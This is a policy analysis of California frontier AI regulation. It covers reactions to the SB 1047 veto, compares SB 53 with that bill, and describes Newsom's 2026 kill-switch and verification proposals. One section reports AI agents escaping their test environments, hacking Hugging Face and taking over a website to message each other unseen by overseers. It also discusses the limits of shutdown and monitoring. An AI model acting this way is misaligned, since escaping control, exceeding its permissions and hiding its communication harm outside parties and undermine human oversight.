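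Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter that thanked the investors and researchers who had fought the bill. He repeated his view that the law should regulate applications of AI, and argued that SB 1047 would have raised costs without making anyone safer. He quoted Newsom's demand for evidence with approval and said lawmakers should rely on science, not science fiction. He did not mention Newsom's statement that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

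Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, objected most to holding developers liable. Brice (2024) reports in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that Casado considered SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI bills before American lawmakers that year. He saw it as a break with 30 to 40 years of software policy.

John Bailey made a calmer version of this argument for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024), he compared the bill to penalizing car manufacturers for accidents. The comparison gives his argument little support, because car manufacturers already have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, and injured people can sue them over a defective design. SB 1047 would likewise have held developers to a standard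 of reasonable care.

Bailey had a better point about delay. If rules slow down work on new drugs, some patients will die who might have lived. He accepted that some concerns about frontier models were legitimate and cited research in which models behaved deceptively, but he wanted more research before new duties were imposed. He did not estimate how much SB 1047 would have delayed any drug, and a safety protocol seems unlikely to cause a long delay.

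The strongest objection in this group was about open models. Timothy B. Lee argued in *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (Understanding AI, 2024) that the bill came "pretty close" to banning large open models. The original developer would have been responsible for many altered copies, so Lee could easily imagine Meta's lawyers deciding that publishing a covered model was too risky. He thought this concern had influenced Newsom, who had mentioned open source at Dreamforce.

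Lee compared AI models to computer chips. A legislator in 1984 might have foreseen hacking, spam and hidden cameras, and required Intel to certify that its chips would not enable them. Lee argued that this would have made little sense, because a chip's danger depends on the device around it. One reader commented on the article that if AI might become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the state should treat its components more like fissile material. Much of the dispute depends on which comparison is closer, which nobody could prove in 2024.

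If these commentators were right about the veto, in 2025 Newsom would favour research and rules for particular applications, and would refuse to make developers liable for what others did with their models.

### Dean Ball's defence

In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, called Newsom "wise" to reject a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew." SB 1047 combined liability rules, customer checks at data centres, a new auditing business with its own regulator, whistleblower protection and a public computing service. Ball thought only the liability rules had received much public debate.

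This is a sensible argument about how to make laws, since mistakes in provisions that nobody discusses may go unnoticed. It does not show that any of the provisions was bad, and Ball liked some of them. He proposed that supporters split the bill into smaller pieces, and suggested audits, whistleblower protection and transparency as subjects.

Ball explained his objections further on a Lawfare podcast with the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024). He thought developers could not know what "reasonable care" required while the technology was changing so quickly, or what would count as a model having "materially enabled" a disaster. He credited the late amendments with making "reasonable care" clearer, because a company could compare its published safety plan with those of its rivals. He also partly answered Wiener's complaint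 that Newsom had offered no input. Ball said the bill's backers had been so unwilling to change its core until near the end that critics felt they were repeating themselves.

Ball agreed with Newsom that size thresholds were a problem, and cited OpenAI's o1 models, released in mid-September, as an example. The models, which rely on extra run-time compute, had the best benchmark results on the market but apparently fell below SB 1047's threshold. The Center for AI Policy used the same models to argue for the bill, because OpenAI had admitted that it could not rule out catastrophic harm from o1-preview. If Ball was right about the compute, SB 1047 would not have covered the model that its supporters were citing as a warning.

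Ball defended the veto but called Newsom's explanation of it "very confusing" and full of contradictions. Rozenshtein said he could read the message a million times and still not know why Newsom had vetoed the bill. Ball's main reason for supporting the veto, that the bill tried to do too much at once, does not appear in the message.

Ball expected California to remain the main venue for AI policy debate for at least another year. His advice also implied that a narrow bill on transparency, audits or whistleblowers would succeed where SB 1047 had failed.

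### A delay with a promise

Some readers focused more on what Newsom had conceded. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called SB 1047 "a promising first step" and welcomed the governor's support for safety rules. IAPP's *Last minute legislative decisions shape California's AI privacy regimes* quotes Clark's promise that Anthropic would seek a consensus the following year. The same article states that Anthropic ultimately thought the bill's core aims would hurt innovation. That is hard to reconcile with Clark's description of the bill's core, meaningful safety policies and some way of checking them, as a prerequisite for a thriving industry. Mowshowitz thought Clark was being diplomatic and was right to be.

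Several law firms also told their clients to expect more attempts to regulate AI. Linklaters wrote that a reformed bill could reach the governor's desk, and that "next time there could be a different outcome". Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* said the veto did not end potential regulation in California, but developers would have to regulate themselves in the meantime.

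This reading rested on Newsom's promise to keep working with the Legislature and his appointment of experts on the day of the veto. The promise alone was weak evidence because it had no draft or deadline. The choice of experts made some supporters of the bill more suspicious. Olle told Politico, in the article reposted as *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, that it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents in charge of guardrails, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Fei-Fei Li answered that it would be ironic to leave out the people who build AI. She added that if her startup gave her a conflict of interest, the big technology companies had one too, and they had long had more influence over policy.

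Li had a point about influence, but a second conflict of interest does not remove the first. In any case, people could check Olle's prediction against the group's report.

A delay also had drawbacks even if Newsom kept his word. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute said in The Hill's *The future of AI rules* that a year was "a lifetime in terms of the generations of these systems", and that regulation would become harder as AI spread through society. Wiener was more hopeful, telling Politico that if the bill's failure led to an actual policy that protected the public, it would be "a win in the long run".

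The prediction here was that the experts would issue their report, the Legislature would pass a revised frontier AI bill, and Newsom would sign it. This was the hardest of the predictions to fulfill because all three things had to happen.

### A turn towards regulating uses

Other analysts read the veto message as a statement about what kind of law California should have. Three days before the veto, Legal Dive reported, the law firm Pillsbury had described the debate as one over whether to regulate "the models and the developers or the applications and uses". Newsom seemed to have chosen applications and uses. The law firm Perkins Coie thought the veto raised questions about the future of sweeping rules that cover only large models, and expected Newsom to favour empirical risk assessments over cost thresholds.

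Colorado's law, which Foley & Lardner had compared with Wiener's bill, was one possible template for regulating how AI is used. KQED, however, contrasted the comprehensive laws of Colorado and the European Union with California's habit of passing separate bills on specific problems. California could therefore regulate uses of AI through one broad law or many narrow ones.

Ball feared the broad version as much as Mowshowitz did. He warned that politicians tend to define "high stakes" uses to include almost everything valuable. "Critical infrastructure", for example, officially includes casinos and ballparks. He said Newsom's own 2023 executive order required companies bidding for state contracts to list their uses of generative AI, and he compared this to asking a business for every way it uses computers.

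Rozenshtein disagreed with Ball on the podcast, saying he thought regulation by sector was the only possible future for AI. He gave the example of lawyers, who must check that a brief written with AI does not cite invented cases. Ball replied that existing law should come first, with new rules only where experience had shown a gap, such as a law against malicious deepfakes. Their positions were fairly close, since the duty in Rozenshtein's example is already part of existing law.

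Some of the bill's disappointed supporters suggested joining forces with unions, actors and critics of disinformation to pass a much broader law. Alexander reports a frequent warning that SB 1047 was the best deal the industry would ever get and that less friendly people would write the next bill. These warnings were partly threats meant to make opponents regret their victory, so they are poor evidence of what anyone was planning.

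On this reading, California's next major AI laws would put duties on people and businesses that use AI in sensitive settings, and drop compute thresholds. Newsom's recent signings and vetoes fit that expectation only loosely, since he had vetoed four bills about particular uses of AI.

### What insiders knew and what they wanted

Most supporters, opponents and analysts were guessing about Newsom's motives. The most useful accounts came from two people who knew his politics and had opposite interests. Jim Wunderman, who leads a Bay Area business coalition that includes major technology companies, told Politico that Newsom was trying to "push AI forward in California" and that the bill would have "put the brakes on it". Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's federation of labor unions, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom's "favorite word is 'innovation'" and that he thought even smart regulation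 got in the way of moving fast.

An ally of the industry and one of its critics described Newsom in similar terms, though neither claimed to have watched him decide. Their description fits his remarks at Dreamforce better than the veto message, in which he expressed concern about small models. Pelosi's reaction supports this reading. Within an hour of the veto, she thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", not big technology companies, to dominate AI. She evidently did not think he was asking for tighter rules on small models.

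The industry was relieved, the sponsors were angry, and hardly anyone on either side argued that SB 1047 should have covered more models. Ball came closest with his point about o1, but he did not want a wider bill.

Many of the speakers also had something to gain. Casado admitted as much, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" Law firms sell advice on new rules, so they have a reason to say that more are coming. Advocacy groups were already campaigning for the next bill. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* asked supporters to post about their disappointment and tag Newsom's account, so the volume of angry comments partly reflects organizing. Interested speakers can still be right, but statements that went against the speaker's own side, such as Ball's criticism of the veto message, deserve more weight.

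The predictions were different enough for SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, to test them.

| Reading | Holders | Evidence they cited | Prediction for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender to industry | The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Policy, Aguirre, Transformer; Wiener in milder form | Lobbying, Newsom's ties to donors, stated reasons that did not fit the bill | Newsom blocks any enforceable safety duties for the largest developers |
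| Sound veto of a flawed bill | Google, LeCun, Ng, Casado, Bailey, Lee | Liability for other people's misuse, harm to open models, lack of evidence | Research and rules for applications come first; developers face no broad new liability |
| Sound veto of an overloaded bill | Ball | Too many policies in one bill, vague standards, the o1 models | A narrow bill on transparency, audits or whistleblowers can succeed |
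| Delay with a promise | Clark, Linklaters, Crowell; Wiener in part | Newsom's concessions, the expert group, his promise to work with the Legislature | The experts report and Newsom signs a revised frontier bill |
| Turn towards regulating uses | Perkins Coie; Mowshowitz and Ball, who both feared it | The passage on deployment context, Newsom's order on state contractors | New laws target sensitive uses and drop compute thresholds |

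## Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. If the objections in the veto message were Newsom's real reasons, SB 53 should avoid most of the faults he found in SB 1047.

Newsom helped shape the text of SB 53, so his signature is stronger evidence of what he wanted than a governor's signature often is. Governors have to accept or reject a bill as a whole. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a press release from the governor's office, quotes Wiener thanking him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions involving the governor's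 office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while SB 1047 was going through the Legislature in 2024.

### What the law requires and leaves out

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, but drops the earlier bill's $100 million cost minimum. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The San Francisco Public Press names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as Bay Area companies above both thresholds.

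These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities, reduce the risk, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

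Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not silence or punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the publication and reporting rules, but only from large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller company that conceals an incident.

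SB 53 leaves out most of what made SB 1047 strict. It has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and no full shutdown requirement. It also drops the yearly audits, the customer checks at computing clusters, and the Board of Frontier Models. A company can comply by writing a modest safety framework and following it. It can later weaken that framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

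SB 53's rule on stolen model weights is also much weaker. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 requires one only if the theft results in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. A report would be most useful before that person has hurt anyone.

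SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the cap comes to $20,000 per life in a disaster that affects 50 people. That figure is a little misleading, because the fine punishes violations of SB 53 and isn't meant to compensate victims. They could still sue, since the law leaves other legal remedies in place.

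### The signing message

In 2024 Newsom had asked for a "delicate balance". In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) presented the new law as the result of pursuing that balance, writing that the working group's report gave California "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and that SB 53 built on it. In the press release, he said the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive.

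Neither document mentions SB 1047 or the veto. Newsom wrote that he had called on experts "last fall" to prepare a report, but not that he had done so on the day he vetoed Wiener's first bill. In the press release, the group's three leaders said that he had asked them "last year" to study the subject, also without linking the request to the veto.

Newsom also wrote nothing about size thresholds, small models or deployment context. He hoped that frontier models would be "responsibly developed and deployed", but "deployed" here refers to releasing a model in general, not to using one in a hospital or a power station. He did not claim that SB 53 had fixed the faults he found in SB 1047, or explain why they no longer mattered.

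Newsom claimed that SB 53 would strengthen California's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" critical safety incidents. The claim about monitoring is fair, since the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports. But the law doesn't let the office test a model or order a company to withdraw one, so any response would rely on other powers or on persuasion.

Much of Newsom's signing message concerns federal policy. He justified a state law partly by the absence of national standards, and Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) quotes his promise to align California's rules with federal ones if Congress adopts standards at least as protective. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a much broader provision that would treat any company complying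 with federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules.

### SB 53 measured against the veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave six grounds on which the two texts can be compared.

| Objection to SB 1047 | What SB 53 does | Did it resolve the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| It relied on size and cost | Keeps the 10^26-operation threshold and replaces training cost with company revenue | No |
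| It ignored deployment context | Applies whatever the model is for, though developers must publish its intended uses | No |
| It missed small, specialized models | Excludes models below the threshold, and all specialized models | No |
| Its standards were too strict | Requires disclosure and compliance with the developer's own framework | Yes, largely |
| It lacked an empirical basis | Follows an expert report that reviewed the evidence but projected no trajectory | Partly |
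| It might not keep pace with the technology | Has a state department recommend new definitions every year, which only the Legislature can adopt | Partly, but with less power to act than under SB 1047 |

SB 53 is in some ways narrower on small models than the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have covered a specialized biology model if it was large and expensive enough. SB 53 excludes such a model at any size because it covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks. The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a startup could raise billions of dollars and train one of the world's most capable models before it had many customers, and still owe only the basic duties.

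The Legislature admitted part of this problem by writing into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further laws. This is a sensible answer to Newsom's worry about a false sense of security, since it tells the public what the law does not cover. But the governor did not repeat the warning in his press release, which praised the law for building "public trust".

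Newsom signed SB 53 even though industry groups had raised his old objection to SB 1047 against the new bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, prints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. They argued that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size" and pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with powerful models. They also quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's general properties, and noted that the group grew out of Newsom's veto.

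The trade groups quoted the working group selectively. Bommasani and colleagues had also written that a threshold based on staff numbers or revenue may be appropriate if the aim is to protect startups, which was one of SB 53's aims. The group's advice can therefore support the revenue threshold as a way to spare small companies, but not as a measure of danger.

SB 1047 would have let officials change its compute thresholds by regulation, but not its dollar amounts. SB 53 lets the Department of Technology propose changes to any part of the main definitions, including the revenue threshold, but only the legislature can make them. If legislators act on those proposals, SB 53 comes closer to the working group's goal of a law that allows changes to what is measured.

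### The case that Newsom was consistent

Newsom's defenders can point out that he kept the promise in his veto message to look for a way forward, "including legislation and regulation". He commissioned the report, waited for it and signed a bill that followed much of its advice. SB 53's public safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports all reflect the group's recommendations, as does its combination of mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public.

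A lighter law also changes the argument about size. One can read Newsom's complaint about "stringent standards" for basic functions as an objection to strict rules based on size alone. If a law mainly requires companies to publish what they already do, covering a harmless model by mistake adds little burden. Heim and Koessler, and later the working group, thought compute could serve as a first filter, and Newsom could have concluded from the group's report that a threshold was good enough for this purpose.

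Newsom could also address deployment context in other laws. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, he signed SB 243 on companion chatbots in 2025 but vetoed the stricter AB 1064. On this view, California needs one law for frontier developers and others for sensitive uses.

The defence is reasonable, but parts of it would also have applied in 2024. Newsom had just signed laws on AI in health care when he vetoed SB 1047, so he could have made the same division of labour then. SB 53 also departs from one of the main points of the working group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential", yet before the final votes legislators removed SB 53's audit requirement, which would not have applied until 2030. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that a law inspired by the motto "trust but verify" was left with more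 trust than verification. As of July 2026, California had not enacted an independent audit requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

### The case against

Newsom had called the choice between regulating by size thresholds and by a system's actual risks "key to the debate", and his office had emphasized deployment context most. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold and takes no more account of deployment context than SB 1047 did. That he signed it suggests these objections did not decide the veto.

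Newsom may have changed his mind, perhaps because the working group showed him how hard it is to regulate catastrophic risks by context. He never said so, even in the signing message, where it would have been natural to mention it. But politicians rarely announce a reversal, so his silence does not rule out a change of mind.

Newsom's worry about false security is harder to reconcile with his signing of SB 53. SB 53 covers roughly the same models as SB 1047 and requires less of their developers, so it should reassure the public less. If Newsom feared in 2024 that people would overestimate a strict law, he had more reason to fear it with a weaker one that he called "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation".

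In his veto message, Newsom had also asked for "severe consequences for bad actors". SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is hardly severe for companies of this size.

### Strictness and liability as the real objection

A third account is that Newsom disliked SB 1047 mainly because it was strict and exposed developers to liability. Of the six objections in the table, strictness is the only one that SB 53 largely resolves. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not make large developers liable for the harms of their models. Wiener stressed this when he announced SB 53's amendments on social media.

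The late changes to SB 53 fit this account. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists 13 recent amendments. Nearly all narrowed the bill or made it easier to comply with, and none made it depend on the context in which a model is deployed. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors.

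Two of the amendments went against what Newsom had asked for in 2024. One excluded models below the compute threshold. The other removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and left the Department of Technology to recommend changes instead. These would have been strange amendments to accept if the governor's office had cared most about covering small models and keeping the law adaptable.

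It is not known which amendments his office requested. Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press they were "unable to answer" questions about who made the edits and why. The outlet later reported that Wiener said in November he could not recall key details of the changes to the whistleblower rules.

The third account also fits Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce, where he worried about a "chilling effect" and California's lead in AI. But this does not show that he gave in to anyone. A governor who sincerely thought strict rules would harm innovation would have made the same two decisions as one who wanted to please donors. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of liability from that of the other burdens, because SB 53 dropped the release ban, the audits and the full shutdown requirement at the same time.

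Strictness was at least part of Newsom's stated reason for the veto. He objected to "stringent standards" in his veto message but didn't explain which ones were too strict. His signing of SB 53 suggests that he would accept a duty to publish and follow a safety plan. He might also have accepted some of SB 1047's other requirements in a different bill.

### What else had changed by 2025

The federal government had become more hostile to state AI laws. Government Technology reported that when the working group published its report in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package. The proposal failed, but it gave Newsom a reason to show that California could regulate AI moderately. At an event with former President Bill Clinton on 24 September, he called the state an "innovator in the absence of federal leadership",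 according to Russell of The Sacramento Bee.

Congressional inaction alone cannot explain the change, since in 2024 Congress had not passed such a law either and Newsom was already open to a California-only approach.

Parts of the industry were more receptive to SB 53 than they had been to SB 1047. Anthropic, whose support for SB 1047 had been cautious, was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. It told legislators that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". After the signing, Meta called the law a "positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But Meta had also launched a political fund to resist AI regulation, Google took no public position, and the main trade groups still opposed the bill.

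This softer stance is hard to treat as a separate cause because companies were responding to a softer bill. The trade groups that wrote to the Legislature welcomed the September amendments, but they also wanted smaller penalties for technical errors and at least 60 days to correct violations. At the Clinton event, Newsom said of the compromise, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry" (Bloomberg Government, *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector*, 2025).

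The Legislature's final votes changed less than the industry's tone. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57–7, a clearly wider margin than SB 1047's 48–16. The Senate's vote was 29–8, almost the same as the 30–9 for SB 1047, so Newsom was not simply following a new consensus among senators when he signed SB 53.

Newsom's national position had also changed, because the next Democratic presidential nomination was now open. A frontier AI law let him claim leadership on an issue where Congress had done little. The Times of San Diego (2025) quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who had worked on federal AI proposals, praising Newsom's "fantastic leadership". It also quotes Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the law might become a "minimum viable product" for a wider consensus.

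Some commentators had attributed the veto to Newsom's ambitions, so those ambitions can explain the signing only if what would help him had changed. SB 53 may have been that change, since it let him appear tough on AI risk without imposing most of the duties the industry had fought. All these developments make the signing weaker evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047. They could explain why he wanted a frontier AI law in 2025, but not why he stopped objecting to a size threshold.

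### Which predictions came true

The people who had read the veto as a delay predicted most accurately what would happen. Jack Clark of Anthropic and the law firms Linklaters and Crowell had expected more attempts at regulation. Within a year, the experts had issued their report, the Legislature had passed a revised bill, and Newsom had signed it.

Dean Ball was almost as accurate and more specific. He had proposed narrower bills on subjects including transparency, whistleblower protection and audits. SB 53 covered the first two, but legislators removed its audit requirement before passing it.

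Newsom's signing of SB 53 disproved the prediction that he would block any enforceable duty on the largest developers. Teri Olle's doubt that his expert group would lead to anything meaningful also looks too pessimistic, unless one considers SB 53 meaningless. But critics of the industry were right about a weaker claim. Scott Alexander thought Newsom had no plan for a stricter bill that also covered small models, and no such bill became law in 2025.

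Wiener had warned in a social media post quoted by Legal Dive that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was broadly true of frontier safety duties until his second bill, SB 53, became law. He was also right to expect little from Congress.

Those who had praised the veto as the end of a bad bill were partly right. Martin Casado had objected mainly to liability, and SB 53 creates none for harm a model causes. But Andrew Ng had wanted lawmakers to regulate applications instead of the technology, and SB 53 regulates frontier developers.

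SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Perkins Coie and Mowshowitz thought Newsom might abandon, and did not make the expected turn towards regulating uses. Perkins Coie had questioned the future of rules that cover only large models, and Mowshowitz had feared unenforceable restrictions on uses. California continued its older practice of regulating particular uses one at a time, with laws such as SB 243.

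Foley & Lardner had suggested that SB 1047 could be a model for others even if it failed. SB 53 reused SB 1047's 10^26 threshold and its plan for CalCompute. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, whose list of reportable incidents closely resembles SB 1047's, including theft of a model and autonomous behaviour that no user requested. The bill allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and was awaiting the New York governor's decision when Newsom signed SB 53.

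Some disappointed supporters of SB 1047 had warned the industry that it would never get a better deal. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that was more favorable to the industry.

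## Newsom's 2026 plans for shutdowns and outside testing

In September 2026, less than a year after signing SB 53, Newsom asked his agencies how California could require a "kill switch" for frontier models and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Both ideas resembled parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 had left out. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire an outside auditor every year.

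### The incidents behind the change

By early September, AI agents from leading developers were known to have left their test environments and attacked outside systems in several cases. OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board for each other. OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it.

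SB 53 was in force by then, but the state said the Hugging Face case did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore not have to tell the state if its AI system broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

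Public alarm grew quickly. A researcher resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders endorsed a call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow its development, as Kuang reported. Newsom issued his order within a week of those endorsements.

### The order of 18 September

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November, or 59 days, to advise him on changes to state law. The agency had to consider whether at least four ideas were technically feasible and likely to work:

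- *Outside evaluators.* Every large frontier developer would have independent verification organizations on its premises to carry out periodic audits and evaluations.
- *Verified documents.* These organizations would also check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file.
- *A kill switch.* Frontier models would need one, and a verification organization would keep checking that it worked.
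- *Wider incident reporting.* Companies would have to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including ones like those that had just come to light.

An independent verification organization is a private body, certified by the state, that assesses AI systems for safety risks. California had created this category only weeks before, when Newsom signed SB 813. He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a registry and standards for AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), but under SB 813 a court may consider a voluntary audit if someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI. Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 2027.

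CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order did not require a shutoff. The order bound state agencies, and new duties for private companies would generally need a law.

Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, questioned whether a kill switch is technically feasible. That depends on what it has to stop. A developer can turn off a model on its own machines, which is all SB 1047 would have required, but it cannot turn off copies that other people have downloaded. A switch is also useless until somebody notices a problem, and Newsom wrote in the order that some of the rogue agents had worked "undetected for months". In such cases, monitoring and prompt reporting may matter more than the switch.

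### The report of 18 November

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes its main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also report more incidents and prepare verified plans for containing a dangerous model. The state would gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

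These proposals went further than Newsom's questions in September. He had asked about a switch that developers would have to build, and the report would let the state order them to use it. He had asked about verification against standards that the verification organizations considered adequate, but under the report's plan the government would define the minimum standards. His four questions did not include the power to cap recursive self-improvement, although he had left the list open.

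Concern about self-improving AI had grown in the meantime. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) traces this concern to a report suggesting that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's AI development, followed by similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Some people expected fully autonomous self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027.

The next day, Newsom's office published *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions that gives more details of the report. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wrote that the state would be able to require corrective action and issue emergency orders. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agreed with the report that verification organizations should first monitor steps towards recursive self-improvement.

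Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI praised the section on verification organizations but noted that it left the Legislature to decide who selects and pays them. An evaluator that the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, even if the state has certified it. Bullock also described the report as banning recursive self-improvement, while the governor's office described a power to cap it. Unlike a ban, that power would have no effect unless officials used it.

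The collection contains only supporters, so it is no guide to how the AI companies or other critics received the plan.

Newsom's office had announced the expert panel on 23 September in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The November release lists four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and legal systems at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. None of the three leaders of the 2024 working group is among them.

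Nelson accused large technology companies of a "cavalier attitude toward risk", in remarks quoted by Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In 2024 Newsom had turned first to Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. His choice of advisers suggests that he was more open to strict advice this time, though the 2024 group also ended up friendlier to regulation than Li's own articles had implied.

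### How the proposals compare with SB 1047

| Proposal in 2026 | What SB 1047 would have done | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut down their models | Required this for training and for copies the developer controlled | Revived, with continuing outside checks |
| The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Left the decision to the developer, unless the attorney general went to court | Stronger |
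| Outside evaluators work on site, and testing covers every stage | Required one outside audit a year | Stronger |
| Outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments | Had the auditor check whether the developer complied with the act | Revived |
| The state sets minimum safety standards | Let developers write their own protocols, subject to reasonable care and state guidance | Stronger |
| Developers report loss-of-control incidents | Required a report within 72 hours, including on some behaviour that no user had requested | Revived |
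| The state can cap recursive self-improvement | Nothing comparable | New |

None of the seven proposals is clearly weaker than its counterpart in SB 1047. Newsom had objected to the bill's "stringent standards" in 2024, but his administration was now recommending stricter ones. The proposals could still change a good deal in drafting. Bullock warned, for example, that the value of incident reporting depends largely on the details of the legal text.

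The proposals also kept company size as a basis for legal duties. SB 53 places its heavier duties on large frontier developers, which it defines partly by revenue. AVERI agreed with the report that heavy spending on AI research and development should put a company in this group, whatever its revenue. That would add well-funded startups with little revenue, which SB 53 leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed a similar spending test in 2025.

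A spending test still measures the company, not where people use its models. Newsom's four questions in September were also about frontier models and their developers. He did not ask about small or specialized models, or settings such as hospitals and power grids. He chose the questions himself, so he could have returned to the objections in his veto message if he still thought they were the main ones.

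The governor's office wrote that "all AI companies" must follow the baseline standards. Taken literally, this would include firms with small models and would address Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 missed them. It would also burden startups far more than SB 1047 would have. The standards might require little of small firms, but the Legislature or a state agency would decide that.

Testing during training is even harder to reconcile with the veto message, because a model in training has no deployment context yet and an evaluator has to judge the model itself.

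### A special session and another order

In an interview with Politico that September, Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI. Kuang reported that the November recommendations could form the basis for the session. When the report appeared, AVERI was still urging Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

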